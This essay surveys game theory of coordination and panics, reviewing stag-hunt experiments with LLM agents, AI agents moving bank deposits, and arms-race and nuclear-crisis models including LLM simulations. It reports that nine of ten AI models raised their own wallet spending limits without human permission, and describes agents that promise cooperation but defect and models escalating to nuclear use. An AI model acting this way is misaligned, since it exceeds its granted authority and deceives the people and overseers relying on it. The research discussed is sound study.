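Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, tested language models in a four-player stag hunt. If all four hunt stag, each gets 10. Otherwise, anyone who hunted stag gets nothing and anyone who hunted hare gets 3. A player should hunt stag if she is at least 30% sure that all three others will. If she thinks it equally likely that none, one, two or three of the others will hunt stag, she puts that chance at 25% and hunts hare.

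In this game, allowing messages made far more difference than the choice of model. When four different models played without messages, they never cooperated, so each received a payoff of 3 instead of the 10 for cooperating. When each player could first broadcast a single non-binding word, cooperation rose to 96.7%. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1-preview showed the same pattern: they never cooperated without messages and always coordinated with them.

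Groups made up of two pairs of models, each pair from one family, cooperated 52% of the time even without messages. Similar models may find it easier to predict each other, though the groups also differed in which models were playing. High ability is not necessary for coordination. In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, Ilami and Heydari (2026) found that ten copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, settled on stag without exchanging messages, however much they could see of each other's past choices.

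Talk was less useful in a social dilemma. In a shared-fund game with punishments, Madmoun and Lahlou found that messages raised contributions from 48% to 71% of the available tokens but cut average earnings from 184 to 128. Models that signalled cooperation became targets for exploitation and punishment. With messages, contributions reached 100% when the researchers raised the fund's growth enough that each model got back every token it put in.

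### Why a promise may tell the listener nothing

The game theorist Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that a promise to cooperate can be worthless even in a stag hunt. His example has these payoffs, with the row player's first:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player plays safe |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **Play safe** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

Cooperating is worthwhile only for a player who is at least 7/8 sure that the other will cooperate. A player who plays safe gets 8 if the other cooperates and only 7 if the other also plays safe. She therefore wants the other player to cooperate whatever she plans to do herself. Since this gives her a reason to promise cooperation either way, the listener learns nothing about her plans from the promise.

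The economist Joseph Farrell was more optimistic than Aumann. According to *Language and Coordination Games* (Lo, 2007), Farrell held that people should believe a promise if the speaker would want to keep it once the listener believed it. Aumann also required that the speaker would want to be believed only when telling the truth.

Aumann's argument is much weaker in Madmoun and Lahlou's game, because a hare hunter gets 3 whatever the others do and so gains nothing by misleading them. The 96.7% figure therefore comes from a setting unusually favourable to communication. Depositors are more like Aumann's players, because they gain when others keep their money in the bank, whether or not they withdraw their own.

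Experiments with people show that this difference matters. In *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (Clark, Kay and Sefton, 1997), both players could send messages before choosing. According to a summary in *Pre-Play Communication and Credibility* (Charness, 1998), people cooperated 77% of the time when the safe option paid a fixed amount. When it paid more if the partner cooperated, they cooperated only 42% of the time, although 81% of the messages promised cooperation. Without messages, cooperation in this second version was 19%.

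Charness got much better results by letting only one player in each pair send a message. He tested 162 people in Barcelona on three games with Aumann's structure. After a promise to cooperate, both senders and receivers cooperated 94% of the time, compared with 35% when nobody could send a message. In a prisoner's dilemma with the same kind of message, senders promised cooperation 80% of the time, but players defected in 90% of all choices.

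The order of speaking and acting also mattered. When receivers knew that the sender had chosen her action before writing the message, players cooperated only 52% of the time after a promise. Schlag and Vida (2015) reach a similar conclusion in theory, finding that in Aumann's game talk about future plans can lead to the efficient outcome, but talk about a choice already made cannot. The models in the stag hunts had the more favourable order, since they spoke before acting. Other players might be less likely to believe an AI agent that had already made its decision.

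### False promises and hidden messages

Some agents may lie even when they gain nothing by it. El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026), in *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, repeated the four-player stag hunt over five rounds with one player that always promised to hunt stag but always hunted hare. The group could never succeed, because success required all four players to hunt stag. The other players hunted stag 98% of the time in the first round but only 43% in the second.

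Mixtral and DeepSeek usually abandoned the stag for good after the first defection and earned 2.42 per round, while Qwen and Llama usually kept hunting it and earned 0.45. Switching was therefore the right choice, and willingness to cooperate is not always a sign of good judgement. These habits may not be stable either, since GPT-4o abandoned the stag for good in every trial with four players but in fewer than half of those with five or six.

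El Mir and colleagues also removed the liar and restricted who could see each player's word. The table shows how often all four players hunted stag.

| Who could see the words | Players knew the arrangement | Players did not know it |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone saw all of them | 70% | 100% |
| Each player saw those of two neighbours | 5% | 100% |
| One central player saw all, the others saw only the central player's | 0% | 80% |

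The missing messages did little harm unless the players knew that some were missing. El Mir and colleagues suggest that the models then began to treat players they couldn't hear from as a risk. A player who sees two promises to hunt stag may also wonder what her neighbours believe about players *they* can't hear from. As in the email game, doubts about what others know can prevent coordination even when everyone wants to coordinate.

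This result is evidence against the reasoning version of the claim, because accurate information about the group left its members worse off. But the prompts that hid the arrangement also left out the number of players, which may have made the game seem simpler. Even when everyone could see every word, success was 30 points higher with these prompts, so the wording must explain part of the effect.

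Liu, Dalton and colleagues (2026), in *Be Careful Who You Trust*, used a program to reverse some players' choices, which changed both what the other players saw and what counted in the game. In groups of five that needed three stag hunters, the success rate fell from 97% with one reversed player to 12% with four. If the original choices had counted, the success rate with four reversed players would still have been 78%. The reversals therefore directly caused most of the drop, rather than a loss of trust.

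Six of the seven models became more likely to hunt stag once the reports they had seen made it worth the risk. The smallest, Llama 3.1 8B, followed this pattern much less closely. The prompt told the models to help the group reach the best equilibrium, so the experiment can't show how readily selfish agents would have given up on the stag.

### Stronger and weaker models in the same stag hunt

*GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison. It tested 15 models on written scenarios about AI risks, including 490 prisoner's dilemmas and 317 stag hunts, such as deciding whether to adopt a safety practice that works only if others adopt it too. The table shows how often a weaker and a stronger model from each of five developers chose the action best for the group.

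| Developer | Model | Stag hunts | Prisoner's dilemmas |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 72% | 79% |
| | GPT-5.2 | 31% | 59% |
| Google | Gemini 3 Flash | 85% | 18% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | 9% |
| Alibaba | Qwen3 8B | 85% | 27% |
| | Qwen3 30B | 38% | 13% |
| Anthropic | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 72% | 75% |
| | Claude 4.5 Opus | 70% | 98% |
| Meta | Llama 3.2 3B | 79% | 77% |
| | Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 84% |

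In three of the five families, the stronger model cooperated far less often in stag hunts, while in the other two, ability made little difference. This is the best evidence here that greater ability can make coordination harder, but it doesn't show that greater rationality was the cause. A selfish rational agent would never cooperate in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, yet GPT-5.2 cooperated more often there than in stag hunts. Gemini 3 Flash behaved more like a selfish agent that trusts others, because it usually cooperated in stag hunts and seldom in prisoner's dilemmas. The small Llama model cooperated about equally often in both, so it may have favoured whichever option sounded more cooperative.

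Playing safe in these scenarios isn't necessarily an error either, because it is the right choice for an agent that doubts the other side enough. How much doubt is enough depends on how much better one outcome is than another, which the scenarios specify less firmly than the order of the outcomes.

Other evidence on coordination is mixed. The 25 models Affonso tested scored similarly on coordination games overall, from 0.62 to 0.85, with no clear differences between developers. In a stag hunt that Tewolde and colleagues added to their benchmark, GPT-4o and the much newer GPT-5.2 often failed to reach the better equilibrium. Contracts solved the problem for GPT-5.2 but not for GPT-4o or Qwen3 30B, perhaps because the contracts were too complicated for the weaker models.

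The effect of ability therefore varies with the game and the agents' tools. Stronger models are often better at using contracts and mediators, but several were less willing to risk relying on others without these tools. None of these studies isolates the effect of ability, because models from the same developer also differ in how they were trained.

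## AI agents that can move bank deposits in minutes

The models that played depositors in these experiments had no real money to withdraw, but other AI agents have started trying to use real bank accounts. US Federal Reserve governor Barr (2026) warned in a speech on 16 November, *Some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence*, that such agents could speed up bank runs. *Fed Governor Warns That AI Can Access Your Bank Account Without Permission* (Charles, 2026) quotes Barr as saying that major banks had found agents trying to act in customers' accounts, and couldn't verify that the agents were authentic, that the customers had consented or that the actions matched the customers' instructions.

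### What banks have seen and what Barr fears

Customers used to have to make each transfer themselves, but Barr said an agent could notice a better interest rate or a sign of trouble and move the money immediately. If many agents did this during a crisis, a run could unfold in minutes, before the bank could raise cash or regulators could step in. The economist Simon Johnson told a congressional subcommittee that a run would take "seconds, not minutes", according to Citizen Portal's *Lawmakers and experts warn agentic AI could accelerate bank runs*.

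None of the incidents Barr described was a run, and the only available count of attempts is small. PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) reports that the broker Charles Schwab blocks Muse, an AI assistant Meta launched in September, dozens of times a week. In October, Schwab, JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup and Bank of America said that outside agents can't move their customers' money, although authorised services can still read balances. Barr also said that traders did not yet widely use generative AI to trade autonomously, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026).

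Barr called for strict authentication, explicit consent for specific actions, technical limits on what agents can do, and constraints based on both rules and values. Agents must not be able to change the technical limits. Charles reports that nine out of ten AI models were able to raise their own spending limits on cryptocurrency wallets from the company Circle without human permission.

Authentication would keep out impostors, but an authorised agent told to protect its owner's savings could still join a run. Requiring the owner's consent to each transfer would slow the agent down, but would also make it much less useful.

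AI agents that can move deposits in minutes could leave officials less time to respond to a run. California's regulator closed Silicon Valley Bank the morning after its run began. In a run that took minutes, only protections already in place, such as deposit insurance, would be likely to help. Speed alone doesn't create the possibility of a run, though. In Diamond and Dybvig's model, depositors all decide at the same moment, so a run already takes no time.

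### How AI enters a model of runs

*Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2024) adapts the global game from the currency attack. Each investor chooses whether to run or stay. Running pays 0. Staying costs *c*, and it pays *b* if there is no crisis. A crisis occurs if the share of investors who get out reaches the system's strength, θ.

Suppose *c* is 0.5 and *b* is 1. An investor at the cutoff again treats every share as equally likely, so staying is worth θ × *b* − *c* to her. This is zero at the cutoff, so θ = *c*/*b* = 0.5. Below the cutoff, everyone misses out on the 0.5 they each could have gained if all had stayed.

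Danielsson and Uthemann consider how AI might change this game. If it gives investors more precise private signals, the cutoff doesn't move, for the same reason as in the currency attack. But behaviour changes more sharply around the cutoff. If errors are evenly spread and can be as large as 0.1, a quarter of investors run when θ is 0.55 and three-quarters run when it is 0.45. If errors are at most 0.01, nobody runs at 0.55 and everybody runs at 0.45. Crises occur in the same cases as before, but with less warning as fundamentals decline.

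To represent speed, they assume that people who try to run succeed only with probability *p*, while AI agents always succeed. Someone who fails to get out is in the same position as someone who stayed. If a share µ of the investors are AI agents and everyone tries to run, the share who get out is (1 − µ)*p* + µ. The cutoff becomes

θ\* = (*c*/*b*) × [(1 − µ)*p* + µ]

With *p* at 0.6 and the same payoffs as before, this gives the following results.

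| Share of investors who are AI agents | Share who get out if all try | Crisis occurs if θ is below |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 0.30 |
| Half | 80% | 0.40 |
| All | 100% | 0.50 |

Replacing people with AI agents makes crises more common because more of the attempted withdrawals succeed. The people in the model are as rational as the AI agents and use the same cutoff, so this doesn't show that rationality makes panics worse. A better banking app that raised people's chance of withdrawing successfully from 60% to 80% would have the same effect, raising the cutoff to 0.40 without any AI.

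The model also doesn't include time. Danielsson and Uthemann write that crises which once took days or weeks could now take minutes or hours, but this is a judgement about markets and doesn't come from the equation. They also write that AI agents are more likely to start a run when slower humans are present. The equation implies the opposite, because adding slower humans lowers the cutoff.

Their argument about shared data relies on Hellwig's finding that sufficiently precise public information can bring back several equilibria. They assume that AI systems trained on similar data put more weight on public information, but also that AI sharpens private signals, which pushes the other way. By Angeletos and Werning's condition, if private errors halve, the public error must shrink by about 30% to offset this. The model doesn't determine whether public or private information will improve faster.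 Even if there are several equilibria, no one withdraws in one of them, so shared data could also help investors avoid a crisis.

The rest of the paper is mostly informed judgement. Danielsson and Uthemann expect firms to trust AI with bigger decisions as it succeeds at routine ones, and then to depend on it in a crisis unlike anything in its training data. They recommend that authorities build their own AI systems, connect them directly to those of private firms and set up emergency facilities that work automatically. Automatic facilities make sense if runs will take minutes, since officials would have no time to negotiate a loan.

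They also treat AI as a rational maximising agent. This is reasonable for studying what rational agents would do, but the language models in Hansen and Lee's trading game ignored other traders even when copying them would have been profitable.

### When many agents run the same model

Barr warned that traders who rely on a few models trained on overlapping data could react to news in similar ways. Shared models can make bank runs more likely or less likely. Suppose a bank has 100 depositors, each with an AI agent, and fails if more than 30 withdraw.

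| Chance that each agent withdraws | Bank fails if agents decide independently | Bank fails if all agents decide alike |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Almost never | 5% of the time |
| 20% | Less than 1% of the time | 20% of the time |
| 40% | About 98% of the time | 40% of the time |

In each row, the average number of withdrawals is the same whether the agents decide independently or all decide alike. When they decide independently, the number who withdraw stays close to that average, so the bank survives if the average is well below 30 and fails if it is well above. When they all decide alike, either everyone withdraws or nobody does. A mistake that would have led five depositors to withdraw now leads all of them to, but an agent that leans towards withdrawing does less damage on average, because sometimes nobody withdraws.

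Sharing a model therefore makes each error more harmful, but it doesn't make agents more likely to withdraw their deposits. That likelihood depends on the model, its instructions and its predictions of what other agents will do. In FRAIL, all five banks survived when the agents were copies of DeepSeek, and all five failed when the agents were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

Agents that share a model may also differ more than this example assumes. The 30 copies in *Ex Machina* chose differently even with identical prompts, and real agents would serve customers with different balances and needs. Their choices are more likely to match if they all read the same false report. Danielsson and Uthemann argue that even a small, coordinated piece of misinformation could set off a self-fulfilling crisis.

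A better model might prevent a run that starts with this kind of error. But suppose 40 of the 100 depositors use a faulty agent that withdraws. The bank will fail, so the other 60 have good reason to withdraw as soon as they see what is happening, however well their own agents reason.

If one company's agents controlled most of a bank's deposits, the company would resemble a single large investor, who has less to fear from other people's withdrawals. Chen and colleagues found that the signs of runs disappeared in funds owned mostly by large investors. The same could happen at the bank only if the agents considered all their customers' interests together, but a customer may prefer an agent that gets her own money out first.

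### Circuit breakers and reassuring messages

The Bank of England was already studying AI agents before Barr's speech. In April, Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reported that the Bank was running simulations and planned to focus on herding. The Bank also rejected a parliamentary committee's charge that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach.

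In her June speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026), the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, warned that agents could amplify volatility if they responded similarly to the same triggers. She described work with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation of central banks, to find out which features of an agent's design cause herding. She also asked whether markets need something like "circuit breakers or kill switches" to limit or stop trading if faulty AI models cause a collapse. She considered it unrealistic for a human to approve everything an agent does.

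She raised the kill switch only as a question, but by late September the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, was calling for one ahead of regulation (Popowicz, 2026, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*). In November, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee wrote in the *Financial Stability Report* (Bank of England, 2026) that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control both individual agents and groups of them, and that shared technologies and providers were creating deeper connections across the financial system.

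According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the committee also warned that widespread use of agents could speed up deposit movements even if each agent worked as intended. This is close to the idea of a panic among rational agents. The committee thought agents were still little used in the most important financial functions, and it wanted safeguards to develop as agents gained authority.

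A survey by the Bank and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority supports this view. Among the financial firms that answered in full, 80% used agents to support decisions that people still controlled, 46% used agents that could act within set restrictions, and only 2% used agents with broad autonomy. These figures cover firms' own use of agents, so they don't measure how many customers would let an agent manage their deposits.

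Breeden's circuit breakers were meant for trading. The nearest equivalent for deposits is suspension of convertibility, which works in Diamond's example because everyone who waits is certain to be paid more than those who withdraw. A halt that only delays withdrawals doesn't provide that certainty. If agents expect a bank to stop paying once 30% of its deposits have gone, and to fail soon afterwards, each has good reason to withdraw before that point. A halt would work better if agents expected the central bank to use the time to lend the bank what it needed.

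A bank can also try to persuade its depositors to stay. In *Bank Run, Interrupted*, Kazinnik used a language model to simulate a representative population of depositors. Each simulated depositor saw a viral post spreading panic, and Kazinnik randomly varied the bank's response. She checked the model's answers against people's, then tested further messages that differed in tone, strength and content. Finally, she used the estimated chances of withdrawal to model how a run spreads through a network.

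Direct, personalised messages with strong reassurance and explicit clauses about survival substantially reduced the simulated depositors' intention to withdraw. Simulation is an inexpensive way to compare messages before a crisis, when testing them on real depositors could itself cause alarm. But this simulation measured what people might intend to do, and an AI agent instructed to protect its owner's money might respond differently.

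Such an agent has two game-theoretic reasons to doubt a reassuring message from its bank. A failing bank would also want to send one, so the message may reveal little. And the agent can't learn from a private message whether other depositors are staying. It might be more useful to publish something agents could verify, like the certified totals of locked deposits in FRAIL, so that each would also know the others had seen it.

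### Deposits that stay because nobody moves them

*AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say* (Crosman, 2026) reports that technical hurdles and depositors' inertia make it unlikely that Muse or another agent will soon sweep consumers' deposits out of their banks.

The technical hurdles may not last. Pape (2026), in *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*, reported that banks had not built their fraud and identity controls for software that acts as the customer. Banks can block outside agents, but some are preparing alternatives. According to Albu (2026), in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*, Bank of America is working out who should be liable for payments that AI authorises, and JPMorgan is building its own tools.

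Albu cites a report by the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, who warned that AI assistants could automatically move household cash into accounts paying between 3.3% and 5%. The average US checking account pays 0.1%, so someone who leaves $10,000 there earns $10 a year instead of at least $330.

Banks have legitimate concerns about fraud and liability, but they also have a strong commercial reason to keep AI agents out of customers' accounts. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo together hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest. Paying 3% on them would cost $47 billion a year, close to half of the three banks' combined earnings.

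A customer who moves money to earn more interest gains whether or not others move too, and she doesn't need to withdraw before others do, so this isn't a panic. But it could make a panic more likely. A bank that loses cheap deposits has to pay more for funding or sell assets, which weakens its fundamentals and may bring it closer to the panic region. An agent that already has permission to move money for a better rate could also use that permission to withdraw it at the first sign of trouble.

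Some of today's stability therefore rests on customers not optimising, though it is hard to say how much. Many insured depositors leave their money alone because it is safe, which is sensible even if they never check on the bank. The uninsured companies at Silicon Valley Bank left quickly once they heard bad news, without needing AI agents. Inertia probably matters most among people who could earn more elsewhere, or whose money is at risk, but who seldom think about it. This inertia may be fading. According to PYMNTS, 37% of the heaviest users of AI now rely on it more than on anything else to handle their money, though such people are not typical.

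Inattentive depositors resemble the two players who each get 10 because they habitually stay. Giving these depositors agents that calculate could turn some of them into players who leave at 60% confidence. Greater rationality could plausibly make real bank runs more common in this way, but nobody has observed this yet.

Agents could also make runs less common. An agent that understood deposit insurance would leave insured money where it was during a false rumour, when a frightened owner might withdraw it. An agent could also divide a company's $2 million among eight banks to keep each deposit within the $250,000 insurance limit. The company would then have little reason to run on any of them, but also less reason to care how much risk the banks took.

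## Two armed rivals who each fear a first strike

Panics can also occur outside finance and between only two players. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether two rational players who both want peace could still attack each other out of fear. In his example, a householder takes a gun downstairs to investigate a noise and meets an armed burglar. Both would like the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar might shoot first if he thinks the householder is about to shoot. This gives the householder a reason to shoot first, and each can work out that the other has this reason.

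### How fear can spiral

The essay became a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*, in which Schelling (1980) uses these payoffs, with the row player's first:

| | Rival holds back | Rival attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 1, 1 | −0.5, 0.5 |
| **Attack** | 0.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

The two rivals are in a stag hunt in which each should hold back if she is at least 50% sure that the other will. A panic is the outcome in which both attack, and neither could have done better by holding back alone.

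Schelling then gave each side a known chance of attacking when it shouldn't, perhaps by accident. He found that these chances don't reinforce each other, though one might expect them to. If each side has a 20% chance of attacking by mistake, planning to hold back is still worth 0.64 and attacking only 0.4, so both plan to hold back, and fear adds nothing to the risk of war. If one side's chance rises above 50%, the other does better to attack, and the first side, knowing this, attacks too, which makes war certain.

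This result requires both chances to be common knowledge. It also assumes payoff-dominance, meaning that the players choose peace whenever peace is the best outcome for both. Schelling admitted that this assumption is questionable when peace is only slightly better than a successful surprise attack.

An imperfect warning system can produce a gradual spiral of fear. Its operators may mistake a seagull for an attacking plane, or the reverse, and on a fixed budget, reducing one error usually increases the other. A side that grows more afraid will react to weaker evidence, which makes it more likely to attack over a false alarm. Its rival then has more to fear and adjusts its own system in the same way.

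Schelling concluded that a side can gain by visibly reducing its own ability to launch a surprise attack, or even by paying for its enemy's warning system. He compared the two sides to distrustful business partners who each keep a padlock on a shared vault, and said that if one partner can't afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him.

### An arms race that almost nobody wants

In *Arms Races and Negotiations*, Baliga and Sjöström (2004) modeled a spiral without false alarms by making each side's motives private. Two states decide at the same time whether to build new weapons. Each knows the drawbacks of building for itself, including any political or moral ones, but not for the other.

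Suppose, for example, that each state's cost of building is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. If neither builds, both get 0. If only one builds, it gains an advantage worth 0.1, minus its cost, and its rival loses 20. If both build, each loses only its cost.

A state with a cost below 0.1 will build whatever it expects its rival to do. There is only a 1% chance that a given state is like this, so there is a 98% chance that both would prefer a world in which neither builds. Yet the game has only one equilibrium, in which both always build:

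1. Each state knows that its rival has at least a 1% chance of building. Building then brings an average benefit of 0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 20, or about 0.30, so any state with a cost below 0.30 builds.
2. A state has a 3% chance of having a cost that low. Its rival can work this out, which raises the average benefit of building to about 0.70.
3. Any state with a cost below 0.70 therefore builds too, which gives others still more reason to build, and so on.

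| Round of reasoning | States build if their cost is below | Chance that a given state builds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 1% |
| 2 | 0.30 | 3% |
| 3 | 0.70 | 7% |
| 4 | 1.48 | 15% |
| 5 | 3.05 | 31% |
| 6 | 6.17 | 62% |
| 7 | Any cost | 100% |

Each state ends up paying 5 on average, although both could have paid nothing.

Baliga and Sjöström give a general condition for this. Let *d* be the loss from being the only unarmed state, and let *F*(*c*) be the probability that a state's cost is at most *c*. An arms race is certain, however small the temptation to build alone, if

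*F*(*c*) × *d* ≥ *c* for every possible cost *c*

In the example, the left-hand side is 2*c*, so the condition holds. It would fail if low costs were rare enough, because the chain would then run out of states to spread through.

The leaders in this game understand their situation perfectly, whereas the political scientist Robert Jervis blamed such spirals partly on leaders who don't understand them. If they reasoned for only two rounds and otherwise held back, each would have a 3% chance of building weapons. Deeper reasoning therefore makes the bad outcome more common even though the game is the same. As in the email game, this depends on shallow reasoners expecting cooperation by default.

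Talking can help, even though every state wants its rival to stay unarmed and so has a reason to sound peaceful. Baliga and Sjöström describe an equilibrium in which states announce "Dove" or "Hawk" before deciding. In the example, it works as follows:

- States with a cost above 1.85, which are 81% of the total, say "Dove" and mean it.
- States with a cost below 0.72 also say "Dove", but build anyway.
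- States in between say "Hawk".

If both states say "Hawk", neither builds, because the message reveals that neither is among the most aggressive. If one says "Hawk" and the other "Dove", both build. Moderately aggressive states say "Hawk" because they care most about matching their rival's choice, so they accept a higher risk of an arms race in return for knowing what will happen. By identifying themselves, they stop the buildup that would have spread from the most aggressive states to the rest. Both states then hold back about 68% of the time, or 96% if the advantage from building alone is 0.001 instead of 0.1.

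Baliga and Sjöström point out that talk can't fix a faulty warning system. Talk is also useless if the advantage of striking first is so large that each side would attack even a rival it knew to be peaceful.

### Why some weapons keep the peace and others do not

In *Conflict and Deterrence Under Strategic Risk*, Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2010) distinguish two motives for attacking. The predatory motive is what a state gains by attacking a peaceful rival, and the pre-emptive motive is what it gains by attacking a rival that is about to attack. When both sides know exactly what peace is worth, peace is possible as long as neither would gain by attacking a peaceful rival, so more destructive weapons always help preserve peace.

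This changes if each side has a slightly different private estimate of the value of peace. As in other global games, the difference matters even when the estimates are extremely precise. For two equally armed sides, the 2008 working paper by Chassang and Padro i Miquel shows that peace can then last only if

value of lasting peace − value of attacking first > value when both attack − value of being attacked first

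In Schelling's game, both sides of this condition equal 0.5, so even a slightly worse outcome for the victim would rule out peace. The table applies the condition to invented payoffs, with lasting peace worth 1.

| Weapons | Attack first | Both attack | Attacked first | Left side | Right side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 0.5 | 0 | −0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Heavier | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.9 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
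| Able to destroy both sides | −9.8 | −9.9 | −10 | 10.8 | 0.1 |

Peace can last when both rivals have light weapons, but not when they have heavier ones that hurt the victim of a surprise attack much more than the attacker. It can last again when the weapons are so powerful that a war would destroy both sides, whoever started it. Chassang and Padro i Miquel use this pattern to explain why nuclear weapons may have deterred war between the superpowers while semi-automatic weapons fuelled civil wars in Africa.

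Unequal strength can also help keep the peace. The stronger side has little to fear from a surprise attack, and the weaker side has little to gain from launching one. But the weaker side still needs enough weapons to deter the stronger side from attacking for gain.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Each turn, both models announced an intention and then simultaneously chose one of 30 actions, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Their actions did not have to match their announced intentions.

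At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions or withdrawing. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, but in two of these a model had chosen a less extreme action and a simulated accident escalated it. GPT-5.2 used tactical weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one.

These results are weak evidence about rivals who both prefer peace. The side that escalated further gained territory at the other's expense, so the models were competing for a fixed prize. In the scenario about fear of a first strike, the models were also told that failing to act pre-emptively meant "certain destruction". Even then, Claude once recognised that both sides might be mistaking defensive preparations for an attack, and de-escalated.

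Playing against a copy of itself did not reliably make a model peaceful. Two copies of GPT-5.2 went 40 turns without using a nuclear weapon, while two copies of Claude used one by the fourth turn. These were single games in different scenarios, so we can't tell from them which model is safer.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested what eight models recommended in 151 scenarios written by experts. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the share of answers recommending the threat or use of nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM. When the researchers asked the same question five times, all five answers matched for only 43% of the escalation prompts.

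No opponent responded to these recommendations, so the study can't show a spiral. But its finding about consistency matters for Schelling's argument. If an adviser's recommendation varies from run to run, a rival has reason to fear an attack even if the adviser usually recommends restraint. Testing a copy of the adviser once would not remove that fear.

### Why rational agents might fight

None of these models could make a binding promise. The commitment version of the claim concerns much more capable agents that could. The Coase theorem, the idea behind the title of Krier's essay, gives this version some support. According to *Bargaining and War* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2013), the theorem suggests that rational agents who negotiate freely will reach the outcome with the largest total benefit, which would normally rule out war. But the theorem assumes, among other things, that the agents have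 complete information and can compensate each other without restriction.

Clifton asks what could still lead AGIs into a conflict that leaves them all worse off than some available alternative. He discusses three main causes, building on political scientist James Fearon's 1995 account of war between rational states.

The first is **private information** that agents have reason to hide. Suppose country A can settle a dispute for 3 or demand more. It thinks that country B has an 80% chance of giving in, which would gain A 10, and a 20% chance of fighting, which would lose A 20. Demanding more is worth 4 on average, so A takes the risk, and one time in five this leads to a war that both would have preferred to avoid. If A knew that B would fight, it would settle. But B has reason to look ready to fight even if it would give in, so A cannot rely on what B says.

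Another cause of war is **inability to commit**. A country may attack a weaker neighbour that is growing stronger, because the neighbour can't guarantee that it won't exploit its strength later. Two countries might prefer drawing lots for a holy site to fighting over it, but the loser would have no reason to accept the result.

The third cause is **miscoordination**, as when Ann stays and Ben leaves.

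Clifton adds that some agents might value harm to their rivals, which would give them less reason to avoid a war. Training could create this preference by rewarding AI systems for outperforming their opponents instead of for doing well in absolute terms.

### Tools for keeping the peace

Very capable AIs might have remedies for all three causes. The best-studied remedy is to let agents read each other's code. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* describes games in which each player submits a program that can inspect the other's before choosing an action.

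*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) follows Tennenholtz (2004) in defining a program equilibrium as a pair of programs in which neither player could gain by replacing only their own program.

In a prisoner's dilemma, both players could submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and otherwise defects. Anyone who changed their program would make the other defect, so cooperation is an equilibrium. But a single extra space would break the match. A more robust program cooperates if it can prove that the other will. Although each program's choice then depends on the other's, a result in mathematical logic called Löb's theorem implies that, with enough computation, both find the proof and cooperate.

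Such a program is even more useful in Schelling's game. It would attack unless it could verify that its rival will hold back, so it would never hold back while its rival attacked. Against a rival that attacks, it does as well as a program that always attacks, and it does better against a rival it can verify is peaceful. An agent would have reason to prefer the program that always attacks only if it feared a rival that punishes conditional cooperators but spares unconditional attackers. Clifton thinks this implausible, though rationality doesn't rule it out.

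The best argument for the commitment version is that it nearly eliminates the panic without requiring either side to trust the other. But it doesn't guarantee peace. Two programs that ignore each other and always attack are also in equilibrium, since neither player would gain by changing only its own program.

Language models can already write programs of this kind. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) reports that they wrote code that analysed an opponent's program and adapted to it. But a short program is much easier to read than the billions of learned numbers that determine a language model's decisions. Each side must also be sure that the code it has read is the code that will run.

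Conditional disclosure addresses the problem of private information. Sometimes agents will all disclose their strength simply because they can prove it. The strongest do so first, so rivals assume that anyone who stays silent is weaker. The next strongest then have reason to prove their strength too, and so on. This fails if the proof would also expose a weakness or a secret technology. With conditional disclosure, an agent would reveal its secrets only if its rival had first committed not to exploit them. If the evidence showed that one side had a 70% chance of winning a war, the rivals could instead hold a lottery that gave that side a 70% chance of the prize, and avoid the destruction.

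The agents could limit what they reveal by having copies of themselves inspect each other and report only what a settlement requires. Clifton cites a 2022 result by DiGiovanni and himself that an efficient equilibrium always exists for agents able to disclose and commit conditionally. Even one-sided disclosure can help a lot. If one state's cost were common knowledge in the arms race example, there would be an equilibrium in which, about 96% of the time, neither state builds.

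Two AGIs could also build a joint successor to carry out their treaty, and hand their power over to it. This could solve the problem of the rising neighbour, because the successor would control the future strength that made the neighbour dangerous. But the AGIs would first have to agree on the treaty, and each would need to check that the other had not hidden anything in the successor's design.

The last remedy relies on similarity. Suppose Ann believes that Ben will make the same choice as her with probability *r*. If she treats her choice as evidence about his, staying is worth 10*r* and leaving is worth 7, so she stays if *r* is at least 0.7. The same reasoning can work in a prisoner's dilemma. In the version where leaving while Ben stays is worth 12, she stays if *r* is at least 0.8.

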